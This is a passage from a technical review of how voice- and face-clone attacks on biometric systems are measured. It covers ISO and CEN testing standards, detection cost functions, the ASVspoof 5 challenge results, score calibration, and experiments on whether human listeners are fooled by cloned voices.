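The choice of operating point can determine whether an attack looks dangerous. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews earlier tests of face recognition. In one case, 3D masks had an IAPAR of 28.2% when the FAR was 0.1%, but the systems rejected the masks when the FAR was 0.01%. In most tests, the systems accepted printed photos and replayed videos over 90% of the time. The notable exception was an algorithm that also rejected many genuine users. According to the review,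 systems that are better at recognising genuine faces seem to be easier to fool.

Services use different settings, so some researchers report results at several. *TetraLoss* (2024), a paper on making face recognition more robust, follows recommendations from Frontex, the European border agency, and gives the RIAPAR at false match rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%.

For a detector, the standard also offers a summary that works in the opposite direction, called BPCER20. The tester adjusts the threshold until the APCER is 5%, or one attack in twenty (hence the 20), and reports the BPCER at that point. Busch tells testers to use this kind of figure instead of the EER. It is less suitable for predicting how a new generator will affect existing services, because they chose their thresholds before the generator came out. But a developer might still use it to learn how many genuine customers a service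 would have to flag to hold the new generator's success rate against the detector to 5%.

### Attacks that bypass the camera or microphone

The standard fits generative models less well than its formulas suggest, because it covers only attacks at the capture device. Playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into a phone's microphone is a presentation attack, which 30107-3 covers. It does not cover injection attacks, such as feeding the same audio file directly into the call or sending a deepfake through a virtual webcam, a program that other software treats as a real camera.

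Evaluators who pass generated files straight to a verifier are simulating an injection attack, whether or not they intend to. Their results may differ from those of a presentation attack using the same clones, because a loudspeaker and a microphone both distort the sound, which may lower the similarity score or add traces that a detector can find. A high acceptance rate for files is therefore weak evidence that the clones would succeed over a loudspeaker, and a low rate over a loudspeaker is weak evidence that they would fail as files.

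The standard also excludes "overall system-level security or vulnerability assessment". The full systems it covers consist of the sensor, the detector and the verifier. They do not include a bank's procedure for resetting passwords or the staff who take over when the automatic check fails. ISO/IEC 19792 (2025), a more general standard on the security of biometric systems, does not fill the gap, since it leaves out requirements for communication channels.

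### Standards for injected audio and video

CEN/TS 18099, a specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), was written for injection attacks. In mid-2026 it was still the only formal specification in use for testing resistance to them, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. CEN approved it in October 2024 for an initial three years. After two years, or around now, CEN is due to ask its members whether to turn it into a full European standard.

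ISO/IEC's project page lists an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, as a working draft. The testing laboratory iBeta expects publication in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article. That may be optimistic, because a working draft still has to go through several rounds of comments and voting. ISO and IEC have also registered a project called *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection*, which will cover how to test deepfake detectors and report the results. Like 30107-3, it excludes wider assessments of system security.

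The first draft of ISO/IEC's international standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), covers attacks that bypass the sensor. It divides an attack into a method of getting data into the system, such as a virtual webcam, and an "instrument", which is the fake itself. A generative model supplies only the instrument. If a system blocks every virtual webcam, every deepfake sent that way will fail, however convincing, so the test can't show how good the generator is. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that a face recognition company's product stopped every attack in an independent test. A developer could not use that result to show that a particular video model is safe to release.

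The draft also has no equivalent of APCER or IAPAR. It requires error rates only for genuine users. An attack counts as a success if it gets through once and the tester can repeat it at least once. The tester gives each successful attack points for difficulty. In CEN's version, the points depend on time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment, access to the product, access to the target's biometric data and how much scrutiny the attack has to survive. An attack that is harder than the level of the evaluation does not count against the product. For the middle of three levels, the draft requires at least ten types of fake, two injection methods and 25 person-days of work. The top level requires fifteen types, three methods and at least 30 person-days.

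Checking only whether an attack can succeed more than once suits product certification, since one reliable way in makes a product insecure. It is less useful for comparing generators. Two models might each produce a deepfake that gets through twice, even though one succeeds on most attempts and the other on one in a hundred. An attacker who is locked out after three attempts would find the first model far more useful. Because clones are easy to make in large numbers, an evaluator can usually measure the success rate.

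The difficulty points could still help. David Yambay of iBeta notes in the sponsored article that an attack's score may fall as technology improves and the attack takes less expertise. A developer could ask how many points a new model would take off an existing attack's score. This would be a new use for the scores, which are meant to grade attacks on a product. Hong and colleagues say that one consumer graphics card can train the models they used in under two hours, so those attacks would probably earn few points for time or equipment.

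### Using the measures outside the standard

Supporters of counting acceptances can reply that testers may still count them outside the scope of 30107-3, as long as they don't claim to have followed the standard. An acceptance rate needs a set of attacks, a system and a threshold, and it is calculated the same way whether or not the attacks came through a microphone. The committee working on injection attacks has also borrowed from 30107-3 in its draft, which repeats the three properties that a fake needs but replaces the physical object with an injected sample.

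Researchers already borrow these measures from biometric testing. *TetraLoss* uses IAPAR for morphed portraits, and Hong and colleagues' "bypass rate" is the same kind of fraction. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* uses controlled stand-ins for attacks rather than a formal ISO or CEN test suite, so it reports an FRR and a FAR and explains that they correspond in concept to BPCER and APCER.

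The reply is convincing about the formulas, but it is easy to use a formula without following the rules that make its result meaningful. The selfie study gives a separate FAR for each of its three types of attack, in line with 30107-3, but its overall figure is the average of the three, not the worst. Hong and colleagues' 82.7% is for a verifier alone. They tested detectors separately and reported EERs, so their figures do not show how many of the clones would get past both. They also assume that an attacker can get the audio to the verifier in good condition. "82.7% of clones accepted by the verifier alone, at a FAR of 0.01%" describes what they measured, whereas calling the figure an IAPAR would suggest that they tested a full system.

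## The case for weighing errors by cost and likelihood

A bank whose verifier accepts 40% of clones has a serious problem if one caller in twenty uses a clone, but almost none if one in a million does. Neither the attack acceptance rate nor RIAPAR reflects this difference. Speaker-verification researchers therefore multiply each error rate by how often they expect the situation to arise and by the cost of the error, then add the results.

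### The detection cost function

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996. Eleven teams took part in 2024, according to Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. NIST scores them with a detection cost function (DCF):

DCF = C_reject × π_right × FRR + C_accept × (1 − π_right) × FAR

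Each C is the cost of one error, and π_right is the prior, the share of trials that the evaluator assumes will come from the right person. NIST (2024) set both costs to 1 and averaged the results for priors of 0.01 and 0.005. At a prior of 0.01, there are 99 wrong-person trials for every right one, so one percentage point of false accepts counts as much as 99 points of false rejects. Those weights would suit a search through many recordings for one person's voice.

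A bank is in the opposite position, because nearly everyone who tries to get into an account owns it. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, imagine a bank that expects 99% of its authentication requests to come from account holders. Rejecting some account holders may cost this bank more in total than letting some fraudsters in, even if each fraud costs far more than each rejection.

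A raw cost is hard to interpret, so NIST divides it by the lower of the costs of two trivial systems, one that accepts everybody and one that rejects everybody. Kinnunen and colleagues compare these to a door lock that opens with any key and a lock that opens with none. A cost of 1 then means that the system being tested is no better than the lower-cost trivial system. A system with a badly chosen threshold can score above 1.

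### Why ASVspoof demoted the equal error rate

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for systems that defend against cloned speech. The 2015 and 2017 challenges ranked detectors by their equal error rate (EER). Wang and colleagues made EER a secondary measure in the fifth challenge.

To find the EER, an evaluator moves the threshold until the two error rates match, which requires knowing which samples are clones. A bank doesn't know which of its callers are clones and has to set its threshold in advance. The two errors also rarely matter equally, so the detector with the lowest EER can be mediocre at the threshold a bank would use. When Kinnunen and colleagues rescored the leading entries from 2017, when the EER was the official measure, the ranking changed noticeably with the assumed frequency of attacks.

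There is something to be said for the EER. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *t-EER*, point out that for a well-calibrated system it is the highest overall error rate that any mix of genuine and fake samples could produce. That makes it a cautious summary when nobody knows the mix. Wang and colleagues accept it for pilot studies and still report it, but their main measure for detectors is now a DCF:

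DCF = β × (share of genuine samples flagged) + (share of clones passed)

β = C_reject × (1 − π_clone) / (C_clone × π_clone)

Wang and colleagues assumed that 5% of samples are clones and that passing a clone is ten times as serious as flagging a genuine sample. That makes β equal to (0.95 × 1)/(0.05 × 10), or 1.9. A one-point rise in the percentage of genuine samples flagged therefore counts nearly twice as much as a one-point rise in the percentage of clones missed, because genuine samples are nineteen times as common and a missed clone is only ten times as serious.

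### Costs for a whole system

How much a detector is worth depends on the verifier behind it. If the verifier already rejects most clones, the customers whom the detector turns away may cost more than the fraud it prevents. *t-DCF* (2018) introduced the tandem detection cost function to account for this, and it became ASVspoof's main measure in 2019. Let F be the share of genuine samples that the detector flags, P the share of clones that it passes, and A the share of clones that the verifier would accept by itself. In the simplified version that Kinnunen and colleagues published in 2020,

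t-DCF = C_reject × π_right × (F + (1 − F) × FRR) + C_stranger × π_stranger × (1 − F) × FAR + C_clone × π_clone × P × A

The three terms are the costs of rejected customers, accepted strangers and accepted clones. Multiplying P by A assumes that the detector and the verifier make their mistakes independently, which, as explained earlier, may be far from true. Kinnunen and colleagues made this assumption mainly for convenience, because it lets one team build the detector and another build the verifier. An evaluator who can run the same clones through both systems doesn't need the assumption.

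The t-DCF also requires someone to choose the costs and priors. In their 2023 paper, Kinnunen and colleagues concede that the choice can "feel arbitrary", and they offer an alternative that needs neither. The tandem equal error rate is the error rate at the one pair of thresholds where all three kinds of error are equally common:

t-EER = F + (1 − F) × FRR = (1 − F) × FAR = P × A

At the t-EER point, strangers and clones get in at the same rate, so the share of intruders using clones makes no difference. The researchers still generally prefer measures with explicit costs. The t-EER also shares a weakness with the ordinary EER, because hardly any service would choose to run at that point.

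Both tandem measures need separate scores from a detector and a verifier, which rules out any system that produces a single score for both jobs. Researchers had been testing such systems with an EER that pooled strangers and clones into one group. The result then depends on how many of each happen to be in the test data, and Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, "strongly discourage" its use. They proposed an architecture-agnostic detection cost function, which needs only the three error rates of the complete system. ASVspoof 5 uses it in this form:

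a-DCF = α × FRR + (1 − γ) × FAR + γ × (attack acceptance rate)

α = C_reject × π_right / (C_stranger × π_stranger + C_clone × π_clone)

γ = C_clone × π_clone / (C_stranger × π_stranger + C_clone × π_clone)

The weight γ is the clones' share of the expected cost of intruders if the system accepted everyone. Wang and colleagues assumed that 94.05% of attempts come from the right person, 0.95% from strangers and 5% from clones, and that accepting any intruder costs ten times as much as rejecting the right person. These assumptions give α as about 1.58 and γ as about 0.84.

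### One verifier under different assumptions

Suppose a verifier rejects 2% of its customers, accepts 1% of strangers and accepts 40% of clones. With ASVspoof 5's weights,

a-DCF = 1.58 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.01 + 0.84 × 0.40 = 0.37

Clones account for about 90% of the total. If γ is only 0.05 and α stays the same, the cost falls to 0.06, even though the verifier accepts the same share of clones.

Keeping α fixed assumes that intruders are as common as before but most of them have switched from clones to their own voices. If the clones disappear and no other intruders replace them, α rises as well. The table shows each case for 10,000 attempts, counting a rejected customer as 1 and an accepted intruder as 10.

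| | ASVspoof 5's mix | Strangers replace most clones | Most clones disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person | 9,405 | 9,405 | 9,895 |
| Strangers | 95 | 565 | 100 |
| Clones | 500 | 30 | 5 |
| Cost of the verifier's errors | 2,198 | 365 | 228 |
| Cost of accepting everybody | 5,950 | 5,950 | 1,050 |
| a-DCF | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The last column has the lowest actual cost, but its a-DCF is more than three times that of the middle column. With so few intruders, accepting everybody would also have a low cost, which leaves the verifier less room to improve. Normalised costs are therefore comparable only under the same assumptions. Kinnunen and colleagues noticed the same effect in the t-DCF, which was higher for the same detectors when they assumed fewer attacks.

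The weights may make no difference when comparing generators. If the verifier and its threshold stay fixed, only the clone term varies, so the a-DCF ranks the generators in the same order as their attack acceptance rates. The weights matter more when a service can move its threshold in response to a new generator.

The thirty invented scores tabulated earlier, ten for each kind of trial, show how the weights affect the choice of threshold. With ASVspoof 5's weights, the threshold that minimises the a-DCF is 0.59, where the a-DCF is 0.57. The verifier then rejects two of the ten customers and accepts three of the ten clones. With γ at 0.05 and α unchanged, the best threshold falls to 0.46 and the a-DCF to 0.14, and the verifier rejects no customers but accepts one stranger and nine clones. A bank that believes clones are rare can save money by letting nearly all of them in, so a low cost to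 the bank is not evidence that a generator is bad at impersonation.

### The ASVspoof 5 challenge

Fifty-three teams entered ASVspoof 5, which had two tasks: building a detector, and building a complete system that would accept only genuine speech from the right person. Each task had a closed condition, in which teams could train only on specified data, and an open condition, in which they could also use outside data and large pretrained speech models that did not overlap with the test data.

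To make the attacks difficult, the organisers trained stand-in verifiers and detectors, and outside contributors tuned their cloning systems to fool both. The contributors then cloned a new set of speakers for the test, which contained sixteen types of attack. None of these appeared in the training data, and seven included extra processing designed to mislead a detector, a verifier or both. The test set for complete systems had about 396,000 cloned recordings and 101,000 genuine ones, all based on English audiobook readings. Each team could submit only once in the final phase.

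Without a detector, the organisers' own verifier had an a-DCF of 0.69. The best complete system achieved 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.07 in the open one, so a good defence can remove most of the weighted error these attacks cause. It may need many components, though. Team T45 won both conditions with systems that combined twelve detectors with one verifier.

These are minimum costs. The organisers calculated them by using the labels on the test data to find the threshold at which each system did best. A working service would have to choose its threshold without those labels. Wang and colleagues report no costs for complete systems at thresholds fixed in advance.

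### Minimum cost and actual cost

They do report such costs for detectors. The minimum DCF uses the ideal threshold, and the actual DCF uses one that follows from the assumed costs and priors. In the summary that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, two entries in the open condition show how far apart the two values can be.

| Entry | EER | Minimum DCF | Actual DCF | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
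| T45 | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.79 |
| T27 | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.19 |

T45 was the best detector in the contest at telling clones from genuine speech, but at the preset threshold its actual DCF was 1, which here means it passed every sample, including the clones. Three of the top four entries had the same result.

The preset threshold works only if a detector's scores are log-likelihood ratios (LLRs). For a given sample,

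LLR = log (probability of the sample if it is genuine / probability of the sample if it is a clone)

An LLR of 0 means that the sample is equally probable whether it is genuine or a clone. With natural logarithms, 2.3 means that it is ten times as probable if it is genuine, and −2.3 that it is ten times as probable if it is a clone. To minimise the expected cost, a service should pass a sample when its LLR is above −log β. For ASVspoof 5 this threshold is −0.64, so the service should pass even a sample that is somewhat more typical of clones, because genuine speech is much more common. A bank that had the same costs but expected only 1% of samples to be clones would use −2.29. Both could use the same detector without recalibrating it, which is the main practical advantage of LLRs.

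T45's scores all lay between 0 and 1, probably because they were estimates of the probability that a sample was genuine. They were therefore all above −0.64, so every sample passed as genuine. To fix this, Wang and colleagues converted each score y to log(y/(1 − y)), and the costs fell sharply. T27's makers had already converted their scores with logistic regression, a standard method of calibration. Neither conversion changes the order of the scores, so the EER and the minimum DCF stay the same.

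The last column of the table, Cllr, measures how good the scores are as LLRs without tying the answer to one threshold:

Cllr = (1 / (2 log 2)) × (average of log(1 + e^(−s)) over genuine samples + average of log(1 + e^s) over clones)

Here s is a sample's score. A detector that gives every sample a score of 0 has a Cllr of exactly 1 bit, so a detector with a higher Cllr is worse than one that provides no information. Confident mistakes receive large penalties. The penalty for a genuine sample is about 0.01 bits if its score is 5 and about 7.2 bits if its score is −5. AASIST, which the organisers supplied as a baseline for the closed condition, had a Cllr of 4.0.

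A detector can have a poor Cllr because it fails to separate clones from genuine speech or because its scores are on the wrong scale. Even a detector that separated them perfectly would have a Cllr of 0.73 if it scored every genuine sample 1 and every clone 0. T45's 0.79 is therefore mostly a problem of scale. Reporting the minimum and actual costs together helps to distinguish the two faults, and Wang and colleagues say that later challenges may use a calibration-sensitive measure as their main one.

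Calibration can also fail when attacks differ from those used to set the threshold, and this is harder to repair. Kinnunen and colleagues set thresholds on one collection of attacks from the 2019 challenge and tested them on another. For cloned and converted speech, the leading detector's t-DCF was 0.037 with a detector threshold chosen in hindsight and 0.326 with one chosen beforehand. For replayed recordings, the best detector's figures were 0.0715 and 0.0718. The researchers suggest that the replays were easier because one simulation procedure had produced them all, whereas the cloned speech came from many systems. A bank faces the harder situation whenever someone releases a new generator, because it chose its threshold using older clones.

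### Likelihood ratios as evidence

Wang and colleagues encouraged teams to submit LLRs partly because forensic voice comparison already reports evidence this way. An expert compares a recording with a suspect's voice and says how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect was speaking than if somebody else was. The expert does not say how likely it is that the suspect was speaking, since that also depends on the rest of the case:

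odds after hearing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the likelihood ratio is 100. If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect was speaking at 1 to 1,000, they rise to 1 to 10, and if it puts them at even, they rise to 100 to 1. Calibration matters because any error in the ratio reported to the court changes these final odds by the same factor. A cosine similarity of 0.8 cannot be used in this calculation until someone has worked out how often same-speaker and different-speaker pairs produce such a score.

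The expert normally compares two explanations, that the suspect spoke or that another person spoke in their own voice. A good clone of the suspect's voice would fit the first much better than the second and produce a high ratio, even though the suspect never said the words. The expert would also need to compare the first explanation with a third, that the recording is a clone of the suspect's voice.

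A service that runs both a verifier and a detector must deal with the same three possibilities. In 2020, Kinnunen and colleagues had no formula for the best pair of thresholds and left calibrating such systems as an open problem.

### Where the weights come from

An obvious objection is that someone has to make up the weights. Kinnunen and colleagues call the prior "subjective", a statement of what the operator believes, and say that the true frequencies are unknown. In their banking example, they set the share of attacks to a small, arbitrary value. NIST has also changed its assumptions, using a prior of 0.05 for the right person in a 2020 challenge, five to ten times the values in its 2024 plan. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 speaker-verification challenge, uses 0.01.

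The assumed share of clones among attempts can decide which system looks better. Shim and colleagues compared two systems that each produce a single score. The first had a lower EER against clones (0.58% versus 1.23%) but a higher one against strangers (1.82% versus 1.27%). The first system had the lower a-DCF when the researchers assumed that 5% of attempts were clones (0.022 versus 0.027), but the second did when they assumed 1% (0.042 versus 0.058).

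The costs are just as open to dispute. Those in the banking example include only the bank's losses, not what a customer loses if the bank refuses a refund, or what a parent loses by sending money after a call in a child's cloned voice. A developer who releases a model affects many services and people, and no single set of weights fits them all.

But metrics that don't state weights still weight errors implicitly. RIAPAR gives rejected customers and accepted attacks equal weight. An EER that pools strangers and clones weights them by their shares of the test data, and about 80% of the recordings in ASVspoof 5's test of complete systems are clones, surely a higher share than among any bank's callers. If evaluators state their assumptions, anyone who disagrees can substitute different ones. Wang and colleagues plotted the costs of T45 and T27 for every share of clones from 0.1% to 99.9%. Kinnunen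 and colleagues did a similar analysis of a strong detector from 2019 and found that it was barely worth having if only one attempt in a thousand was an attack.

An evaluator can also work out how common clones would have to be before they mattered. For the verifier that rejects 2% of customers and accepts 40% of clones, each genuine attempt costs an average of 0.02 and each clone an average of 4. Clones therefore cost the bank more than false rejections once there is more than one clone for every 200 genuine attempts. If a new generator raised the acceptance rate for clones to 80%, the break-even point would be one in 400. The bank may not know its exact attack rate, but it may well know whether the rate is above or below one in 200.

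The frequency of attacks depends partly on how well they work, but a formula with a fixed prior doesn't account for this. If a new generator doubles the acceptance rate and fraudsters respond by making twice as many attempts, the cost of fraud quadruples, while the formula shows it only doubling. A developer who uses today's attack rate to judge an unreleased model will therefore tend to underestimate the harm, and should also calculate the cost at the higher attack rates that the release might cause.

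## The case for testing whether people are deceived

In January 2024, thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with a cloning service that cost as little as $5 a month. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) uses the case to introduce its experiments on human listeners. No verifier checked the voice, so the clone only had to convince whoever picked up the phone. The same is true of a fake call from a grandchild or a chief executive.

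Supporters of human testing think that most harm from impersonation comes from deceiving people, so evaluators should test whether a generator's output deceives them. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) states the premise that a voice has much less potential to deceive if listeners can reliably tell it from a real one. On this view, an encoder's score or a verifier's decision is at best a proxy for a listener's judgment.

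### Three kinds of test

In a real-or-fake test, people hear one clip at a time and say whether the voice is real or artificial. The test shows whether a clone passes as human speech, but a clone could pass and still sound nothing like the target.

A same-speaker test fills that gap. People hear a real recording of the target followed by a clone, and say whether the same person is speaking in both. Unlike the 1-to-5 similarity ratings that developers collect, these yes-or-no answers can be compared directly with the answers people give for two real recordings of one person, or of two different people.

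A test most closely resembles real fraud when the people being tested aren't warned. In such a test, researchers use a cloned voice to call or message someone who has no reason to expect a fake, and record whether that person hands over a code, hangs up or calls back on a known number. None of the listening experiments below does this, although Barrington and colleagues did not tell the people in their same-speaker test that some of the voices were artificial.

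People's actions matter as well as their beliefs. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people often went along with scam calls despite voicing suspicion. A real-or-fake test would count those people as safe.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Percent correct, the usual result of a real-or-fake test, mixes up how well people can tell clones from real voices with how readily they answer "real" when they are unsure. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of real voices that a listener calls real, and F the share of clones that the same listener calls real. Then

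d′ = z(H) − z(F)

C = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is 0 for someone who cannot tell clones from real voices. Response bias, c, is negative for people who lean towards "real" and positive for people who lean towards "fake". Here are three invented listeners who each heard equal numbers of real voices and clones.

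| Listener | Real voices called real | Clones called real | Percent correct | d′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 93% | 69% | 62% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Clara | 62% | 38% | 62% | 0.6 | 0 |

Anna and Ben are equally good at telling the voices apart, but Ben gets fewer right because he trusts nearly everyone. Ben is better than Clara at telling the voices apart, yet they have the same percent correct, and he falls for far more clones than she does. An evaluator therefore needs both d′, which measures how well listeners can tell the clones from real voices, and F, the rate at which this particular audience fell for the clones.

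The distinction changes how one should read *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 real-or-fake judgements on speech from 138 generators, and compared the results with a 2021 version of the same game. Players recognised fakes about as often as before (71.2%, down from 72.9%), but they recognised real voices only 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7%. They conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech, not worse at hearing fakes.

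But suspicion alone would have helped players catch more fakes. If their sensitivity had stayed the same, they should have caught about 80%. Calculated from the group averages, d′ fell from 1.21 to 0.92 while C moved from 0 to 0.10, so players seem to have become both more suspicious and less able to tell the difference. (Some of the real recordings were also new in 2026, which could account for part of the change.)

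C works like a verifier's threshold, except that it depends on what people expect and nobody can set it. Players of the game could see that fakes were common, whereas someone answering the phone at home expects almost none. If a person with a d′ of 0.92 accepts 99% of genuine calls, the formulas imply that they will also accept about 92% of clones, compared with 29% in the game. That is a long extrapolation from one set of averages, but it suggests that people catch far fewer fakes in ordinary life than in the laboratory.

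### Experiments on cloned voices

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a service from ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, and recruited 604 listeners. About half the listeners judged whether pairs of recordings came from the same person. When a clone was paired with a real recording of its target, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. A general habit of answering "same" can't explain this result, because the median listener gave that answer for every pair of real recordings from one speaker but for only 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices.

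The other listeners took a real-or-fake test. They called 67% of real voices real and 39% of clones real, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. So the same clones look very convincing in one test and only moderately convincing in the other. A developer who wanted a reassuring number could truthfully report that people spotted 61% of the clones.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found clones harder to spot. The researchers played 40 real voices and 40 clones to 50 British listeners, who called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. The average d′ was 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers repeated the test with another 50 people and added AI voices that weren't copies of anyone, listeners called 72% of the real voices and 70% of the clones human, with a d′ of 0.13.

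Both teams used ElevenLabs' instant cloning, but their results may differ because Lavan and colleagues supplied about four minutes of speech per person, while Barrington and colleagues supplied only two short recordings. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths, noise and hesitations from every clip, real or cloned, reasoning that a fraudster would screen out obvious faults. That may have removed the best evidence that a speaker was human. In Barrington and colleagues' real-or-fake test, every listener who heard them correctly classified six recordings, all of them real, with audible background noise, mouth clicks and "ums". Even if a fraudster cleans up a clone, the victim is used to genuine calls that haven't been cleaned up, so a d′ near zero may exaggerate how well these clones would do against ordinary speech.

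Lavan and colleagues also found that the other voices in a test affect whether listeners judge a voice to be human. Listeners called the same 40 real recordings human 81% of the time when the rest were generic AI voices, but 62% of the time when the rest were clones. An evaluator comparing two generators should therefore mix clones from both with real voices in one session.

The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026) describes how Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, measured persuasion instead of belief. Hyun's team analysed more than 7,000 pitches on the television show *Shark Tank* and over 2,000 crowdfunding campaigns, then ran four experiments with advertisements. People were more easily persuaded by voices whose timbre resembled their own, and campaigns did better when the speaker's voice was close to the average for the intended audience. The research did not test cloned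 voices, and an impostor usually copies someone the victim knows rather than the victim. But it suggests that the sound of a voice alone can influence people, an effect that asking them whether the voice is real or fake would not measure.

### Faces and video

The evidence on faces is less useful for judging impersonation because the AI-generated portraits mostly show invented people. The studies therefore test whether a face looks real, not whether it looks like a particular person's. According to Barrington and colleagues, people in earlier studies did no better than chance at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. Lavan and colleagues cite experiments in which people called AI faces human more often than they did real faces, which would make d′ negative.

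Results for video vary widely. Barrington and colleagues cite some studies in which viewers did only slightly better than chance on clips of people talking. They also cite a large study of political speeches in which viewers were right at least 80% of the time, and most of them already knew the speaker. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, who were right 55.5% of the time across all media and 62% of the time for audio. All of these results are percentages correct, so they share the weakness described above.

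A recorded clip is also a poor substitute for a live call, in which the viewer can ask an unexpected question or ask the caller to turn sideways, and the software has to respond in real time. A finance worker has already paid out $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with a fake chief financial officer, but one case doesn't show how often such calls succeed. To estimate that, researchers could have volunteers hold short video calls with real colleagues and with actors using software to look like those colleagues, and record how often each kind of caller gets what they ask for.

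### Familiar voices, phone lines and urgency

Most listeners in these experiments did not know the people they were hearing, whereas a parent who gets a call from a "daughter" has years of experience with the real voice. *VIPBench* reviews research showing that people match unfamiliar voices by comparing how they sound, and often mistake two recordings of one stranger for two people, but do so less often with voices they know. Familiarity might therefore help a parent notice that a clone gets a habitual phrase wrong, or it might lead them to blame the oddness on a cold or a bad line. The benchmark records whether listeners could name the speaker, but it used public figures, whom people know much less well than their own children.

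The phone line matters too, because a traditional call cuts out high and low frequencies, which may remove traces of synthesis along with some of what makes a voice recognisable. Many people in Barrington and colleagues' experiments said they had listened for background noise, but the average noise level had no significant effect on how well they did. To test the effect of a phone line fairly, researchers need to send real and cloned clips through the same one.

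Bhatti and colleagues tested scam calls. They wrote four short scripts about bank fraud, taxes and prizes, and had human speakers and AI voices that did not copy anyone read each one in a calm and an urgent tone. The 22 participants were right only 37.5% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so they must have heard some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. (The paper reports a d′ of about zero, but 37.5% correct implies about −0.6 if both kinds of error were equally common.) With only two human speakers and two AI voices, the result may come down to those four voices. The experiment is also weak evidence of how people behave under pressure, since nobody stood to lose money. Barrington and colleagues point out that their own listeners gave the voices their full attention, and that people may be easier to fool when they are paying less attention.

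### Do clones that fool verifiers also fool people?

If the same clones passed verifiers and deceived people, automated tests could replace more expensive human ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested five cloning tools on both in *From One Stolen Utterance*. They cloned the voices of more than 7,000 speakers, each from a single recording of under 15 seconds, and submitted the clones to several verifiers. They also played pairs of clips, one genuine and one cloned, to 30 people at a Chinese university and asked which clips were genuine and whether both came from the same speaker.

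The paper's summary gives success rates above 96% against verifiers and 68% against people, but the two figures come from different tools. The 96% is for XTTS against one verifier, and the 68% is the share of ElevenLabs clones that listeners called genuine. The table gives results for listeners and for two of the other verifiers.

| Tool | Accepted by ECAPA-TDNN | Accepted by Resemblyzer | Heard as the same speaker | Called genuine |
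|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 86% | 74% | 67% | 68% |
| XTTS | 91% | 77% | 62% | 52% |
| VALL-E X | 81% | 86% | 56% | 62% |
| DDDM-VC | 33% | 50% | 43% | 38% |
| FreeVC | 11% | 4% | 57% | 35% |

The 68% is more alarming than it looks, because the listeners knew they would hear clones and called only 69% of the genuine voices genuine. d′ for ElevenLabs is therefore about 0.02, which means listeners could barely tell its clones from genuine voices.

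Verifier results and human judgments broadly agree about which tools are dangerous. The three text-to-speech tools at the top of the table beat the two voice-conversion tools both at passing verifiers and at sounding genuine. FreeVC is an exception, because the verifiers rejected nearly all its clones, yet people judged 57% of them to be the target's voice, about the same share as for VALL-E X. An evaluator who relied on these verifiers would have called FreeVC almost harmless. Some of the 57% may come from a tendency to answer "same", which can't be measured here because Wang, Chen and colleagues report no results for pairs of different people.

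*VIPBench* provides a much larger comparison, with 124,876 same-or-different judgements from 1,290 listeners. They judged a clone and its target to be the same person 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one person and 26% for two different people. The benchmark also compares these judgements with cosine scores from eleven speech models. Resemblyzer did best, with a correlation of 0.66 between its scores and the share of listeners who answered "same". After allowing for random variation between listeners, it explained 61% of what a perfect model could. It agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, more often than most individual listeners did.

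A good encoder can predict a crowd's opinion reasonably well, but less well for clones. With all eleven models, listeners answered "same" to high-scoring artificial voices less often than the results for real recordings would predict. The 0.66 figure also covers pairs of different people and thousands of blends of two voices, which makes it easier to achieve. It isn't evidence that, among clones of the right person, higher-scoring ones fool more people.

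Müller and Choong's game included voice clones from ASVspoof 5, whose makers had tuned them to get past verifiers and detectors. Players caught 85.9% of these clones, the highest rate for any group of generators, but only 61.3% of the speech from commercial services. Tuning the clones to fool machines evidently did not help them fool people, and some of the tuning may have made them easier to catch, since processing that misleads a machine can make a voice sound strange.

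Human mimics offer another way to compare automatic speaker verifiers with human listeners. In *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification*, Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019) used one verifier to search 7,365 celebrities for voices like those of six untrained Finnish volunteers. The volunteers practised imitating the celebrities it matched them with, and the researchers tested the imitations on a second verifier and on listeners. In both tests, imitation generally brought the volunteers no closer to their targets. The volunteers changed their speaking rate a good deal, but changed their pitch and the resonances of their vocal tracts only modestly.

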